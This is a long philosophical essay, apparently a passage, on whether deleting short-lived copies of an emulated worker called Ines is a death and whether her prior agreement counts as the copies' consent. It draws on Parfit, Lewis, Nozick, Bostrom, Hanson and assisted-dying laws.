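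The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza discussed nearly the same case as the firm's in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They were replying to the objection that artificial minds deserve less concern because someone can duplicate them. Suppose one being splits into five, each with full memories of its earlier life, and someone kills one of the five ten minutes later. To them, this seems "less of a tragedy" than killing a being that never split. They thought this difference might affect who should take on risky tasks, especially if the being could plan the split in advance.

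But the ability to be copied can also make a death worse. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare an 80-year-old woman who can expect ten more years with an artificial twin who can expect a thousand, and suggest the twin's death is arguably the greater tragedy. It may be greater still if the twin could have split into a thousand others with lives just as long. They are unsure how to weigh these factors, but see no general reason to value artificial lives less.

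They firmly rejected one defence an employer might try, that the copy owes its existence to the job and should be grateful for its hour. In their example, a couple have a child whom they would not have had if they had expected to pay for him until he was 18. On his ninth birthday they decide they would rather have a boat, so they kill him painlessly. The killing is plainly wrong, even though he had eight happy years that he would not otherwise have had. Ines's copies, unlike the child, remember an agreement, but they too owe their lives to someone who would rather not pay for more.

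Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) discusses emulations that are damaged or in distress when they are created. If it would be wrong to end the life of a human patient in the same condition, it may be wrong to delete the emulation, and researchers could end up caring for many patients they can't cure. Sandberg points out that an emulation's experience can stop without its permanent death, because researchers can archive it until someone is able to help. He adds that archiving is no better than deletion if the emulation is never run again, so it might need a right to be run at some point as well as a right to be stored.

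His distinction also helps with Ines's copies. If a copy dies when it stops running, archiving it is no kinder than deleting it. If it dies when it loses its chance to resume, an archived copy dies only when its state is lost or when the last person who might have restarted it gives up on doing so.

### An hour, a week and a year

At 1,000 times human speed, a copy could experience a week in about ten minutes of clock time and a year in just under nine hours. An employer could therefore have a copy work through a year-long project in a single day and then end it.

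On Parfit's theory, the loss grows with the time since branching. He compared the traveller with an old man whose replica has been living its own life for 40 years. When the old man dies, he leaves behind someone who remembers his youth but has shared nothing with him since. Parfit thought this better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival. If the two had separated only ten days or ten minutes earlier, he thought it would be about as good as survival. A copy that had run for a week would fall within that range, but one that had run for a year probably would not, since it may have made friends, changed its mind about its work and begun things that Ines knows nothing about. Ines would also have changed over that year.

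Aaronson's rule gives a similar curve for a different reason. The firm can replace an hour of auditing by paying for another hour. Replacing a year of work costs 8,766 times as much, and a second copy might not repeat a discovery the first made by luck.

On McMahan's account, if the copy's own future is the one that counts, deletion harms the copy about as much after a minute as after a year, because the copy loses nearly the same future either way. Anyone who thinks the copy is a new continuing thing will also count its deletion as a death, however briefly it ran. On these views, shorter jobs are no gentler, and they greatly increase the number of deaths. One worker who lives for a year does the work of 8,766 who live for an hour, so the firm that uses the shortest copies kills the most people. On Parfit's view, the same firm does the least harm per copy.

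The two approaches therefore have opposite implications for how long a job should last, and a compromise such as a week wouldn't satisfy both. An employer could satisfy both by archiving copies, or by letting long-running copies continue.

### What philosophers and the public think

David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice surveyed professional philosophers about a machine like Parfit's, which destroys the traveller and rebuilds them from new matter. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014) reports the answers of 931 philosophers in 2009. About 36% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, 31% the view that the traveller dies, and the remaining third chose neither. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) reports that in the 2020 survey about 35% chose survival and 40% chose death. The second survey went to many more departments, so the larger share choosing death need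 not mean that anyone changed their mind.

The 2020 survey also included a question about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. About 54% thought the person would die and about 27% thought they would survive. That question is relevant to whether the human whose brain became Ines survived the scan, but Ines's copies are already software, so the question about the machine is closer to their situation. Neither question covers branching, and a philosopher who would use the machine to travel to Mars might still refuse to be the one left on Earth with a failing heart.

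About 44% of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 favoured a psychological view of personal identity, compared with 19% for a biological view and 15% for a further-fact view. Only 35% thought that a person survives teletransportation, so some of those who favour a psychological view presumably think that the psychological connections must have the right cause, such as the continued working of one brain. Parfit thought that any cause was enough, and the argument that ending a copy is like forgetting a few hours depends on his being right about this.

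There is less evidence about what the public thinks, and it concerns copying more than deletion. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), Sara Weaver and John Turri tested the common philosophical assumption that people think a person can be in only one place at a time. Their participants consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at once. This fits Hanson's idea of a copy as part of a larger person, and suggests that emulations might adopt that idea more easily than philosophers would expect. It does not show whether participants would think someone had died if the person in one of those places disappeared.

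## Who has consented, the original or the copy?

Ines agreed to the deletion once, before she was copied. Afterward she and her ten copies all remembered agreeing, and the firm was about to delete the copies. The firm can claim the copies' consent only if the person who agreed was each of them as well as Ines. Philosophers who write about one person dividing into several disagree about whether that is possible.

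### If eleven people said yes together

David Lewis's "Survival and Identity" (1976) gives the firm its best case. Lewis thought of a person as a series of stages, each of which is the person during some brief period. Stages belong to the same person when memory, intention and character link every one of them to all the others. Two such series run from Ines's childhood through nine o'clock. One continues to the letters she answers afterwards, and the other to the end of the fourth audit. Neither the Ines who answers letters nor the auditor remembers what the other did, so Lewis would count two people who share every stage up to the split. With ten copies and an original, he would count eleven.

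Lewis counted people as one for as long as their lives coincide, so people could still talk about one Ines at breakfast. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, found it strange to count an apparently ordinary person as two because of a later event. He compared it to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. On Lewis's view, nobody can tell at the time of an agreement how many people are making it. If the firm had cancelled the job at one minute to nine, one person would have agreed. If a thief later started another copy from the state saved at nine, that copy would also have agreed, to a plan that did not include it.

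It is also unclear what the eleven agreed to. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, discussed someone who knows they are about to divide into two people, one of whom will die soon afterwards. Until the division, the two share every thought, so neither can have a separate wish "that I survive". They can only share a plural wish, which may be weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive").

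If consent works in the same way, the mind that said yes could not have agreed to deletion on behalf of the fourth copy and to continued life on behalf of Ines. It could only agree that "the firm will delete ten of us and keep one". All eleven agreed to that, but none of them agreed that "the firm will delete me".

Lewis thought the weak wish might be enough. He described the life insurance in Justin Leiber's *Beyond Rejection*, in which a company records your mind from time to time and, if you die in an accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Someone who would be fairly content with this cover mostly wants at least one of the original and the person in the new body to survive, and Ines's arrangement satisfies that wish. Parfit objected that the survivor is the wrong person. The fourth copy might well agree with Parfit if the firm told it that its wish had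 been met because Ines was alive.

Lewis assumed that people who will later separate share every thought until they do. David Mark Kovacs argues in *The Problem of Too Many Mental Tokens Reconsidered* that they cannot share every thought. A pain has earlier and later parts, but the thought that grass is green does not, since nobody thinks "grass" first and "green" afterwards. If someone keeps thinking it while dividing, the two resulting thoughts cannot be later parts of one thought with a common beginning. Kovacs concludes that there were two thoughts from the start, and that the same is true of beliefs.

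Kovacs's example is Tamar, who has brain cancer. Surgeons divide her into one person who can expect at least 30 more years and another who will die within three months. Before the operation, Tamar believes that she will see her children grow up. If Kovacs is right, two people hold that belief, one of them is wrong, and neither can find out which she is. Kovacs does not discuss agreements, but if agreeing is like believing, there were eleven agreements, one of them the fourth copy's own. When the fourth copy agreed, it could not have known that it was one of the ten. Kovacs considers such unknowable facts about oneself a serious drawback of the view and knows of no good way to avoid them.

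Theodore Sider's *All the World's a Stage* defends the "stage view", on which a person is a single brief stage. "I agreed" is then true if the speaker is connected in the right way to an earlier stage that agreed, so the fourth copy can say it as truthfully as anyone can say what they did yesterday. But before the split, Ines could say just as truthfully both "I will be deleted" and "I will spend the hour answering letters", and the firm would have her agreement to both.

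### If the copy is someone new

Most people would probably say that there was one Ines at breakfast, who agreed that her copies would be deleted, and that ten other people came into existence at nine. On this view, Ines was entitled to let the firm copy her mind, as she might let it use her photograph, but she could not consent to the deletion of the copies on their behalf, just as she could not consent to the deletion of her colleagues.

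Robert Nozick's account of identity explains why the original would still be Ines. In *Personal Identity through Time* (1981), he proposed that "to be something later is to be its closest continuer". A continuer's properties have to grow out of those of the earlier thing, so an exact double of you that formed by chance elsewhere in the universe would not count. To be the original, a continuer also has to be close enough to it and closer than any rival, so if two tie, neither is the original. Nozick imagined someone measuring you and building an exact duplicate, with your goals and apparent memories, while you carry on as before. He judged that you continue to exist and the duplicate is not you.

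His rule gives the same answer for Ines only if she is closer to her earlier self than the copies are. Her mind and theirs are identical at the split, so she must be closer in some other way, such as her program having stayed on its computer. The firm could easily remove that difference by stopping Ines at nine and starting all eleven from the saved state, each on a new machine. Under his rule, none of them would then be Ines, and even the one who went back to her letters and collected the fee would be relying on an agreement that someone else had made.

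Nozick did not think that a tie had to be like death. *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* (Cooper, 2008) explains that he thought the person could see each continuer as the nearest thing to their own survival that the world offers, and care about each as they care about themselves. Parfit replied that this view may be satisfying but is still wishful thinking. It would also be a fragile basis for the firm's claim, because it depends on Ines seeing the copies as herself, and a copy with half an hour left might not see Ines as itself.

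Nozick also considered short overlaps like the one between Ines and her copies. In his example, surgeons move half of a sick person's brain into a healthy body, and the old body lingers for an hour, two days or two weeks. If the old body had died at once, the patient would have survived in the new one, and Nozick thought it unfair for anyone "to be doomed by an echo of his former self". He thought the new person would still be the patient if the old body lingered for a minute, but not if it lingered for three years. Ines's copies last 3.6 seconds by the clock, so they closely resemble the echo. But Nozick was concerned with the person who goes on living. He left open who had been living during the overlap and what had happened to them.

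### Can a remembered promise bind?

A copy of Ines remembers negotiating the deal, understands its terms and has the character that accepted them, so its position differs from that of a stranger whose deletion she had agreed to. Hanson pointed out in a comment on Overcoming Bias that all copies of an emulation are equally well informed about any deal it made. A reader in the same discussion did not trust himself to make deals that all his future copies would be happy with, and added that "Regrets are real". Both can be right, since a copy can know the terms of a deal without being a party to it.

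The copy may still feel like a party to the agreement. Econlib quotes a passage from *The Age of Em* in which Hanson expects copies to feel that they are the same person when they split to carry out a plan they had already made, and to see themselves more as different people when they openly disagree. A copy would therefore feel bound by Ines's word while it was happy with the plan, but might stop feeling bound as soon as it objected.

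Liberman's *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* gives some support to the idea that the copy is bound. On this theory, a promise expresses that you have resolved to do something, and resolving commits you to doing it, all else being equal. The fourth copy already has Ines's resolve when it starts, so it may start with the commitment too. But the theory also relies on the speaker expressing the resolve publicly. If the copy is a new person, Ines expressed the resolve and the copy only remembers doing so.

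A more practical reason for letting obligations pass to copies is that people could otherwise escape them by dividing. We normally think that only the person who did something deserves punishment or reward for it. In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan (2023) imagines a society where people can choose to divide and do not much care whether they themselves continue. If dividing ended the original person, wrongdoers could avoid punishment this way, and the rule would be useless. The same goes for debts. If Ines borrowed money at one minute to nine and none of the eleven owed it a minute later, no one would lend to emulations.

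Several philosophers accept that responsibility can pass to people who did not do the deed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes the view that responsibility requires only psychological continuity, even if more than one person is continuous with the wrongdoer. Effingham's *Fission Theories of Original Guilt* (2022) examines a similar assumption, "Successor Responsibility", because some theologians explain inherited guilt for Adam's sin by supposing that we all split off from Adam. Sebo's *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that even if each agent lasted only a few seconds, we would still be responsible for most of our past actions. Nozick, discussing his overlap cases, thought that if one branch commits a murder planned before the split, we may punish the survivor. He was much less sure if the branch had thought of the murder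 on its own.

So the fourth copy could well inherit some of Ines's obligations, including the duty to keep the client's secrets and perhaps the duty to do the audit. But that would not give the firm permission to delete it. A promise puts a duty on the person who makes it, whereas consent releases someone else from a duty, in this case the firm's duty not to kill the copy. A new government minister may have to answer for a predecessor's decision, but that doesn't mean the minister agreed to it. Inherited debts also have limits. In English law, a dead person's debts are paid from their estate, and their children do not have to cover any shortfall. The fourth copy received none of Ines's property, yet the firm wants to take its life to satisfy her promise.

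Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) quotes a story by Parfit about a man who tries to settle in advance what his later self can do. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing.

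The Russian overrules his later self because that self will have worse values. Ines has no such reason. A minute after the split, the fourth copy has the same values as she does, and the only important change is that it now knows which of the eleven it is. If it objects to being deleted, the objection comes from the same character whose agreement the firm is relying on. The Russian also stands to lose only his land, and he will live with the consequences himself.

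### One bargain, eleven sets of interests

Just before Ines is copied at nine, the deal looks excellent to her, because she will earn ten fees and keep her hour for her letters. At a minute past nine by the copies' time, the Ines who is answering letters has the fees and the rest of her life. Each copy has fifty-nine minutes of accounts left to read before it is deleted, and will never spend any of the money. The total gain has not changed, but the gains and losses now belong to different people.

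When people agree to something that will hurt later, the person who suffers ordinarily also gets the benefit. Someone who books a painful dental operation will suffer on the day but will also have better teeth. A copy that agrees to be deleted may not benefit. If it shares Parfit's theory, it might count Ines's future as a good enough substitute for its own, and the fees would then benefit it in a way, but a copy that cares about its own next week gets nothing.

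In defending Lewis, Noonan argues that people who share a mind can only think "we" until they divide, when each gains the ability to think "I" and an interest of their own. If so, the fourth copy's separate interest could not have influenced the agreement, which was made before the division. Sharing a mind lets all eleven agree on Lewis's account, but it would also prevent any of them from asking whether the deal is good for them individually. Ten of them would have had a reason to refuse if they had been asked one second later, after the division.

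The firm could give each copy a share of the gains, for example by letting it decide who receives its fee. That would make the bargain fairer to the copies, but it would not show that they had agreed to it.

### Ten chances in eleven

Suppose the original and its ten copies wake just after the split in identical rooms, with nothing to show which is the original. Each knows that ten of the eleven are copies. If each is equally likely to be any of the eleven, its chance of being a copy is 10/11, or about 91%. With one copy the chance would be 1/2, and with *n* copies it is *n*/(*n* + 1).

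An emulated worker's memories of surviving past splits are falsely reassuring. Hanson's emulated plumber splits into a thousand copies every day, and only one continues to the next day. After 20 years, the plumber remembers 7,300 splits and has survived them all. But any copy with those memories must have survived every earlier split, because the firm deleted the others, and its chance of surviving today is still one in a thousand.

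If the agreement was a bet with a one-in-eleven chance of being the one who carries on, it was a terrible one. Suppose Ines could otherwise expect to live 44 more years. Only one of the eleven people would get those years, an average of four each, in exchange for ten auditing fees. Hardly anyone would knowingly accept that, so an emulation that agrees cheerfully probably doesn't think of it as a bet. More likely, it assumes it will be the one who carries on, or thinks of the copies' hours as time it will forget.

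Whether there was a bet at all depends on who the copies are. If they are new people, Ines ran no risk when she agreed, because she was certain to be the original. The copies had already lost when they came into existence, so they never had a chance to win. The 91% applies only afterwards, to anyone in one of the identical rooms, possibly including Ines, who doesn't know which person they are.

Noonan argues that on Lewis's account, too, there is nothing to be uncertain about beforehand. He is replying to Jacob Ross, who imagined a man called Clive choosing between two operations. After one, a single person emerges and is tortured for ten years. After the other, Clive divides, and a coin toss decides which of the two people is tortured for ten years and which for nine. Ross objected that on Lewis's account Clive should expect 9.5 years of torture if he divides, which absurdly gives him a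 selfish reason to prefer the operation that creates a second victim. Noonan replied that nobody expects 9.5 years. If Clive divides, there were two people all along, and each knows that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine. Neither can ask "Will I be the one who suffers for ten?" because neither can yet single themselves out. Similarly, the eleven who shared Ines's mind knew exactly what would happen to them as a group, so there was nothing further for them to bet on.

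The agreement was a real gamble only if Kovacs is right, because only then was there already a fact about which of the eleven each one was. Even then, agreeing to a gamble does not mean agreeing to every outcome. A patient who accepts a 1% risk of dying in surgery has not given the surgeon permission to kill them. The firm could reply that its case is closer to a lottery, where the players agree to the rule that decides who loses. That is a fair answer to a copy who asks "Why me?", since each of the eleven faced the same odds, but a weaker answer to "Why delete anyone?", because the firm deletes on purpose, after the result is known, when it could still choose otherwise.

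The firm could turn the arrangement into a real lottery. It could give all eleven an audit, let each of them accept or refuse the odds for themselves after the split, and draw the survivor at random at the end of the hour. Each would then have one chance in eleven of carrying on. But the survivor would remember a client's private books, which is one of the things the firm wanted to avoid, and nobody would have spent the hour on the letters.

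### Saying yes after the split

Under the plan Ines agreed to, a copy learns that it is a copy as soon as it sees an account to audit. It can then think "I", whichever theory of the split is right, and it knows that the firm means to delete it and not Ines. If it agrees then, the consent is the copy's own on Lewis's view, Nozick's, Kovacs's and the plain view that the copy is a new person. Carrying on with the audit would not be enough to show consent, because the copy might do that out of habit or loyalty to the client while hoping that the firm would change its mind about the rest of the plan.

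To consent, the copy would have to answer a question about its own deletion after learning that it was a copy, and its answer would have to affect what the firm did. The earlier agreement would still be useful, because it is good evidence of what the copy will say. The copy would also already know the terms, so the question need not take long, and even ten seconds is less than 0.3% of an hour's task.

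The firm would have to ask each of the ten copies of Ines, because they only remember saying yes. If it asked one copy, saved its state just after it agreed, and started the other nine from there, those nine would still only remember saying yes.

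## Does agreement count when copies are chosen for giving it?

Suppose Ines's firm does ask every copy, after the split, whether it accepts deletion. If the firm wants fewer refusals, it can stop copying the people whose copies refuse and make more copies of the people whose copies agree, without threatening or deceiving anyone. Before long nearly every worker it starts will say yes, and most will probably mean it.

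### From one in a thousand to nearly everyone

Suppose only one of 1,000 emulated people would accept deletion after an hour's work. Employers copy that one, doubling the number of willing workers in each round, and leave the other 999 alone. After 10 rounds there are 1,024 willing emulations, slightly more than half of the population. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576, or 99.9%. The other 999 still refuse, but their answers would barely affect a poll.

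If a fraction *p* agrees at the start and the willing multiply by *g* in each round, the willing share after *n* rounds is *pgⁿ*/(*pgⁿ* + 1 − *p*). If only one person in a million agreed, reaching the same 99.9% would take just ten more doublings. Animal breeders need many generations because offspring only partly resemble their parents, but a copy has all of the original's character. Employers could even skip the rounds. Bostrom imagined them using the best trainees as templates for millions of new copies every day.

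A survey in that world would correctly find that almost everyone accepts deletion. It wouldn't show what people in general accept, because 99.9% of the people the employers started with refused. A million copies of one person also don't amount to a million opinions, since they all rely on the same reasons and will all be wrong if the reasons are bad. This doesn't make any single copy's agreement invalid, because people consent for themselves and an unusual person can do so as well as anyone. But near-unanimity among the workers only shows that employers hired those who agreed.

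Readers who commented on *Superintelligence 18* thought employers might not have to search hard for people willing to be copied. One pointed out that if a large share of people would create low-paid copies of themselves, finding them would take little selection. Another expected some people to allow copying with almost no assurances about what happened to the copy. Egoists who do not identify with their copies were the obvious candidates, and this reader thought there were probably many of them already.

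Those egoists would make bad task copies. An egoist agrees because whatever happens to the copy happens to somebody else. The copy is just as egoistic, but it is the one who will be deleted. A firm that relied on the originals' signed agreements would therefore recruit some of the people whose copies were most likely to object.

An employer would do better to watch how copies behave in their last minutes and reuse the templates whose copies gave no trouble. Shulman traced many of the productivity gains to deleting copies "without objections from the individual emulations being deleted", and selecting templates this way would certainly produce copies that don't object. But some of them may be silent because they have worked out that complaining won't help, not because they accept being deleted.

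### A good morning to be asked

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the worker employers would end up with. He wakes well rested, in a state his employer has prepared for loyalty and productivity. He remembers years of intense training, graduating at the top of his class, a holiday, a good night's sleep, and then a rousing speech and stirring music. He is eager to start work. The thought of dying at the end of the working day doesn't trouble him much, because emulations with "death neuroses" would work less well and employers would not have picked them.

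The employer has chosen a person who takes death lightly, and has also chosen the moment at which to copy him. Choosing the moment might be enough on its own to get agreement. Suppose Ines would refuse deletion on 999 mornings out of 1,000 but would agree on the morning after a triumphant office party. If the firm saves her state that morning, every copy made from it will begin in the mood to agree. Someone who volunteers after a stirring speech can normally reconsider the next day, but the copy's whole life may be over before the mood wears off.

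Bostrom doubted that it would matter much whether such workers were slaves or free. If competition pushed wages down to the cost of running the workers, either kind would get only the necessities. If a law kept wages higher, investors could copy workers who were happy to hand the surplus back. He thought employers of emulations could get quite far toward finding such workers just by choosing among existing human characters.

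### Would they be slaves?

The economist Bryan Caplan put a similar point to Hanson on Econlib in 2016. *The Age of Em* bases its predictions about emulations on how ordinary people behave, but also says employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why that group would not consist of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve their employers without complaint. He also asked why employers would not motivate them by threatening hunger, pain or sudden death, and carry out some of the threats to make the rest believable.

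Hanson replied, in a passage Caplan quoted in a second Econlib post, that he had been careful not to rule out emulations being slaves, but saw no good reason to expect that most would be. Most people in history have not been slaves, even when competition was strong, and threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. He thought the best comparison was with the few hundred most productive people alive today, and he doubted that torture would make them more productive.

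Caplan answered that the research Hanson relied on concerns workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, worked in fear of execution, and soon produced a bomb. Slave owners often punished people pointlessly because they could not tell how much each person could do, but Caplan expected employers to know much more about emulations, most of whom would be copies of a few exceptional people.

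Caplan's two predictions partly conflict, because an employer who can copy humble workaholics has little reason to threaten them. Employers would mostly threaten workers they had not managed to replace with more docile ones. A copy that agrees under threat has not consented. It is harder to say whether a copy has consented when nobody threatens it and it agrees cheerfully because the firm only copies people who do.

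### Finding a willing person

The firm's best defence is that Ines was the sort of person who accepts deletion before anyone thought of copying her, and nobody altered her mind to make her willing. People who defuse bombs or work on high scaffolding are also unusual in the risks they accept. A fire service turns away applicants who panic on ladders, and this casts no doubt on the consent of the people it takes on. Someone who isn't frightened may even judge the risk better.

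Some theories of autonomy, or governing oneself, support this defence because they hold that it matters how a person came by their desires. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student and Beth is an easy-going one, until a dean hypnotises Beth and gives her Ann's attitude to work. The two now have the same attitude, but it is natural to think that Ann is still autonomous and that Beth's autonomy is badly damaged. A firm that picks willing people is like a dean who admits more students like Ann, whereas a firm that edited a worker's mind until the worker agreed would be treating the worker as the dean treated Beth.

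Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, went further and defended designing intelligent robots so that they want to serve human ends. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, summarise him as arguing that robots who enjoy serving, and whose desire to serve would survive careful reflection, are like a cheerful employee who enjoys washing dishes for a living. If Petersen is right about designed desires, a firm that looks for desires people already have should be even easier to defend. But he was defending service, and the dishwasher in this comparison isn't deleted when the work ends.

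The comparison with the fire service has a similar weakness, because the service wants its recruits to come back alive. It also takes on a whole person, who will have bad days and second thoughts, while the firm can keep copying Ines as she was on one good morning. And the firm profits from the answer it selects for. If a surgeon earned a fee for every patient who agreed to an operation, and could rewind the conversation and ask again at a better moment until the patient said yes, nobody should trust the patient's consent, even if the surgeon never lied or tampered with the patient's mind. The firm could remove some of this suspicion by letting someone with no stake in the answer choose the morning, or by asking Ines on ten ordinary mornings and copying her only if she agreed every time.

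The claim that nobody altered a mind may also eventually stop being true. If employers test for willingness, among other qualities, in Shulman's repeated training rounds, each round keeps whatever happened to make the worker more willing. After 50 rounds the template might accept things that the human it came from would have found appalling, although no engineer set out to change its attitude to death.

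### Sun Probe

Schwitzgebel and Garza mainly discuss artificial minds designed from the start. Their hardest example is Sun Probe, a conscious and intelligent spacecraft whose first act is to dive towards the Sun. For three days it adjusts its instruments as its scientific theories change, then it dissolves. Its makers have given it values that put the mission first, and it will feel immense pleasure at the end. It knows that they made it this way, happily approves, and believes that it freely chose the mission.

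They find it easier to condemn the case of a talking cow in a Douglas Adams novel, which comes to the table, recommends its own steaks and is keen to be eaten. They argue that the cow is the diners' equal but values its life less than their dinner, and that the fault lies with whoever designed it. They therefore propose that anyone who makes an AI with the moral status of a human should give it a proper sense of its own worth.

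Sun Probe does not clearly break this rule. A passionate human scientist might think such discoveries worth dying for, and Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that they find something beautiful about the probe. But they worry about how it came by its wishes. They contrast it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, and slowly settles on a career as a solar scientist. Second Probe ends up with the same values and makes the same dive, but they think its choice is more fully its own because it had years to try out other values. They conclude that makers should give any AI that can reflect on its values enough time and experience to explore them and perhaps change them. Without that opportunity, they say, it is unclear whether even the cow can properly consent.

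A task copy falls between the two probes. Suppose engineers copied Second Probe on the launch pad and sent the copy into the Sun while the original went home. The copy would remember growing up and choosing its career. If it shares Second Probe's past, as Lewis's theory would allow, its choice has the history that Schwitzgebel and Garza ask for. If it is someone new, it began to exist on the launch pad already decided, much like Sun Probe, and only seems to remember thinking it over.

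Ines's copies are in the same position. The firm cannot easily improve it by giving them more time, because trying out other values might take years and each copy has only an hour.

### What a willing copy thinks it is worth

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, asks whether the finished person respects itself, regardless of how it came to be that way. He has no objection to modest ambitions. His example is Cam, who has cleaned his university's student cafeteria since graduating in the 1980s, and who spends his free time reading and riding his motorcycle through the desert. Cam chose this life because it suits him, and a robot that chose a similar life for similar reasons would quit if its conditions became bad. Caplan's humble workaholics might pass or fail this test, depending on whether they would ever stand up for themselves.

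Schwitzgebel applies the same standard to sacrifice. He thinks it is probably admirable for a soldier to die for comrades or a child, but a mistake to die to save a child's left hand, or to spare a comrade a 5% risk of death. By this standard, a copy that regards deletion as its own death, and accepts it to save the firm a small storage bill, values itself far too little. A copy that shares Parfit's view and expects to lose only an hour does not undervalue itself, although it may be wrong about what it is losing. Both copies would say yes and the firm would select both, so telling them apart would require asking each one why it agrees.

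Bales considers AIs that are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy serving, could leave whenever they liked, and want nothing unrelated to their service. He thinks creating them would impair their autonomy, partly because everything they want depends on what someone else wants. He compares them with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Bales accepts that people could create beings to serve them to some extent without impairing the beings' autonomy, as long as the beings had a wider range of desires. His complaint hardly applies to Ines, who has friends, opinions and letters to write, or to her copies, who have the same attachments.

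Bales's other complaint fits the firm much better. He argues that a person's autonomy suffers if they have their desires because those desires serve whoever created them, whatever the desires are. Human parents usually avoid this because they don't have children as tools. If each copy is a new person, the firm created ten people with Ines's willingness because that willingness is profitable, though it may not have created the willingness itself. If the copies are Ines, the firm has merely given more work to someone who already wanted it.

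Bales, like Schwitzgebel and Garza, rejects the defence that such workers owe their existence to the job. He argues that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. If a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table, he may wrong her even if the meal does her no harm. Bales thinks there are strong reasons against creating willing servants, but that other reasons might outweigh them. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski thinks making artificial servants with the moral status of people may well be immoral, but that the criminal law should allow it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile. Workers whose employers chose them because they accept deletion every hour might fall under that exception.

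### How much proof a yes needs

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenMind, that builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Like the employers Shulman and Bostrom describe, the company keeps returning her to her most productive states, and it gives parts of her work to short-lived copies. To make her safe, its engineers deceive her, erase her memories and adjust her mind until she holds the values they want.

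Bradley and Saad doubt that OpenMind could justify its treatment of Emma by getting her to consent. She could not have consented to the process that produced her consent, because the process came first. The company has also deceived her too thoroughly for her to be well informed, and it has changed her so much that her agreement at one stage does not guarantee her agreement at another.

These objections are weaker against Ines's firm. She was an adult with settled views before the firm copied anyone, and she knew the terms. An hour of auditing will not change a copy's character much, though the copy may change its mind about being deleted.

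Their remaining objection applies to her firm as well. They argue that consent needs stronger evidence when someone has engineered it for a treatment that would normally do severe harm and that mainly benefits others. They point out that doctors need much better evidence of consent from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment. Ines's firm may have searched for the person most likely to agree and chosen the morning on which to ask. A hospital that accepts such a kidney does neither, so the firm needs more evidence than the hospital does.

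## Would the copy's agreement satisfy the consent rules for assisted dying?

Assisted dying laws specify how much evidence of consent a doctor needs before helping to end a life. If deleting one of Ines's copies is a death, we can use those rules to test her agreement. Anyone who thinks the copy only forgets an hour will find the test pointless, since nobody needs two witnesses before drinking enough to forget an evening.

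Oregon's voters approved the Death with Dignity Act in 1994. Under the current text in the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes*, a doctor prescribes a lethal drug and the patient takes it, but nobody may inject it. In Canada, section 241.2 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code*, as it stood in October 2024, lets a doctor or nurse practitioner give the drug. In the Netherlands, ending a life on request is still a crime, but the Government of the Netherlands' *Is euthanasia allowed* describes an exception for doctors who meet six "due care" criteria. The regional committees that review reported cases (the RTE) give the criteria in English in *Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding*.

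New York has the newest of the four laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 6 February 2026, as News12 New York reported, and it took effect on 5 August, according to ABC7 New York's *New York's medical aid-in-dying law takes effect statewide* (2026). The House of Commons passed an assisted dying bill for England and Wales by 23 votes in 2025, but opponents in the unelected House of Lords prolonged debate until time ran out. On 11 September 2026 the Commons rejected a nearly identical bill by 286 votes to 270, as Pylas (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*.

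Nobody wrote assisted dying laws with software in mind, but each consent rule protects patients from a particular danger that Ines's copies may also face.

### One sound mind, ten times over

Oregon requires the patient to be an adult who can make and communicate health care decisions. If either of the two doctors involved suspects that depression or a psychiatric disorder is impairing the patient's judgment, a psychiatrist or psychologist must rule this out before the patient can get a prescription. New York requires a mental health evaluation for every patient. According to RTE's *Euthanasia in the Netherlands*, Dutch patients must be able to understand their situation, consider alternatives and assess what their decision implies. These rules stop doctors from acting on a wish that comes from mental illness rather than the patient's own judgment.

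Each copy starts with Ines's mind, so it would pass a psychiatric assessment as easily as she would. A psychiatrist who interviewed her just before the copying would in effect have interviewed every copy.

A copy that is a few minutes old could fail a strict reading of the age limit, which is 18 in all but the Dutch law. But lawmakers use age as a rough sign of maturity, and a copy that remembers decades of adult life has that maturity. Lawmakers also disagree on the number. The Netherlands accepts requests from competent children of 12 if a parent agrees, and from 16-year-olds if the doctor has consulted the parents.

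Passing this test tells us less about a copy than about a patient, though. Psychiatrists screen for depression because it is the usual danger when a very ill person asks to die. With copies, a firm can create the opposite danger. If it saves its template the morning after a successful office party, the copies could be too cheerful to mind dying, and a psychiatrist who followed Oregon's rule would find no depression and sign the form.

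### Whose idea was it?

All four laws require a voluntary request. Canada excludes requests made "as a result of external pressure". In Oregon, coercing a patient into making a request, or exerting undue influence, is a Class A felony.

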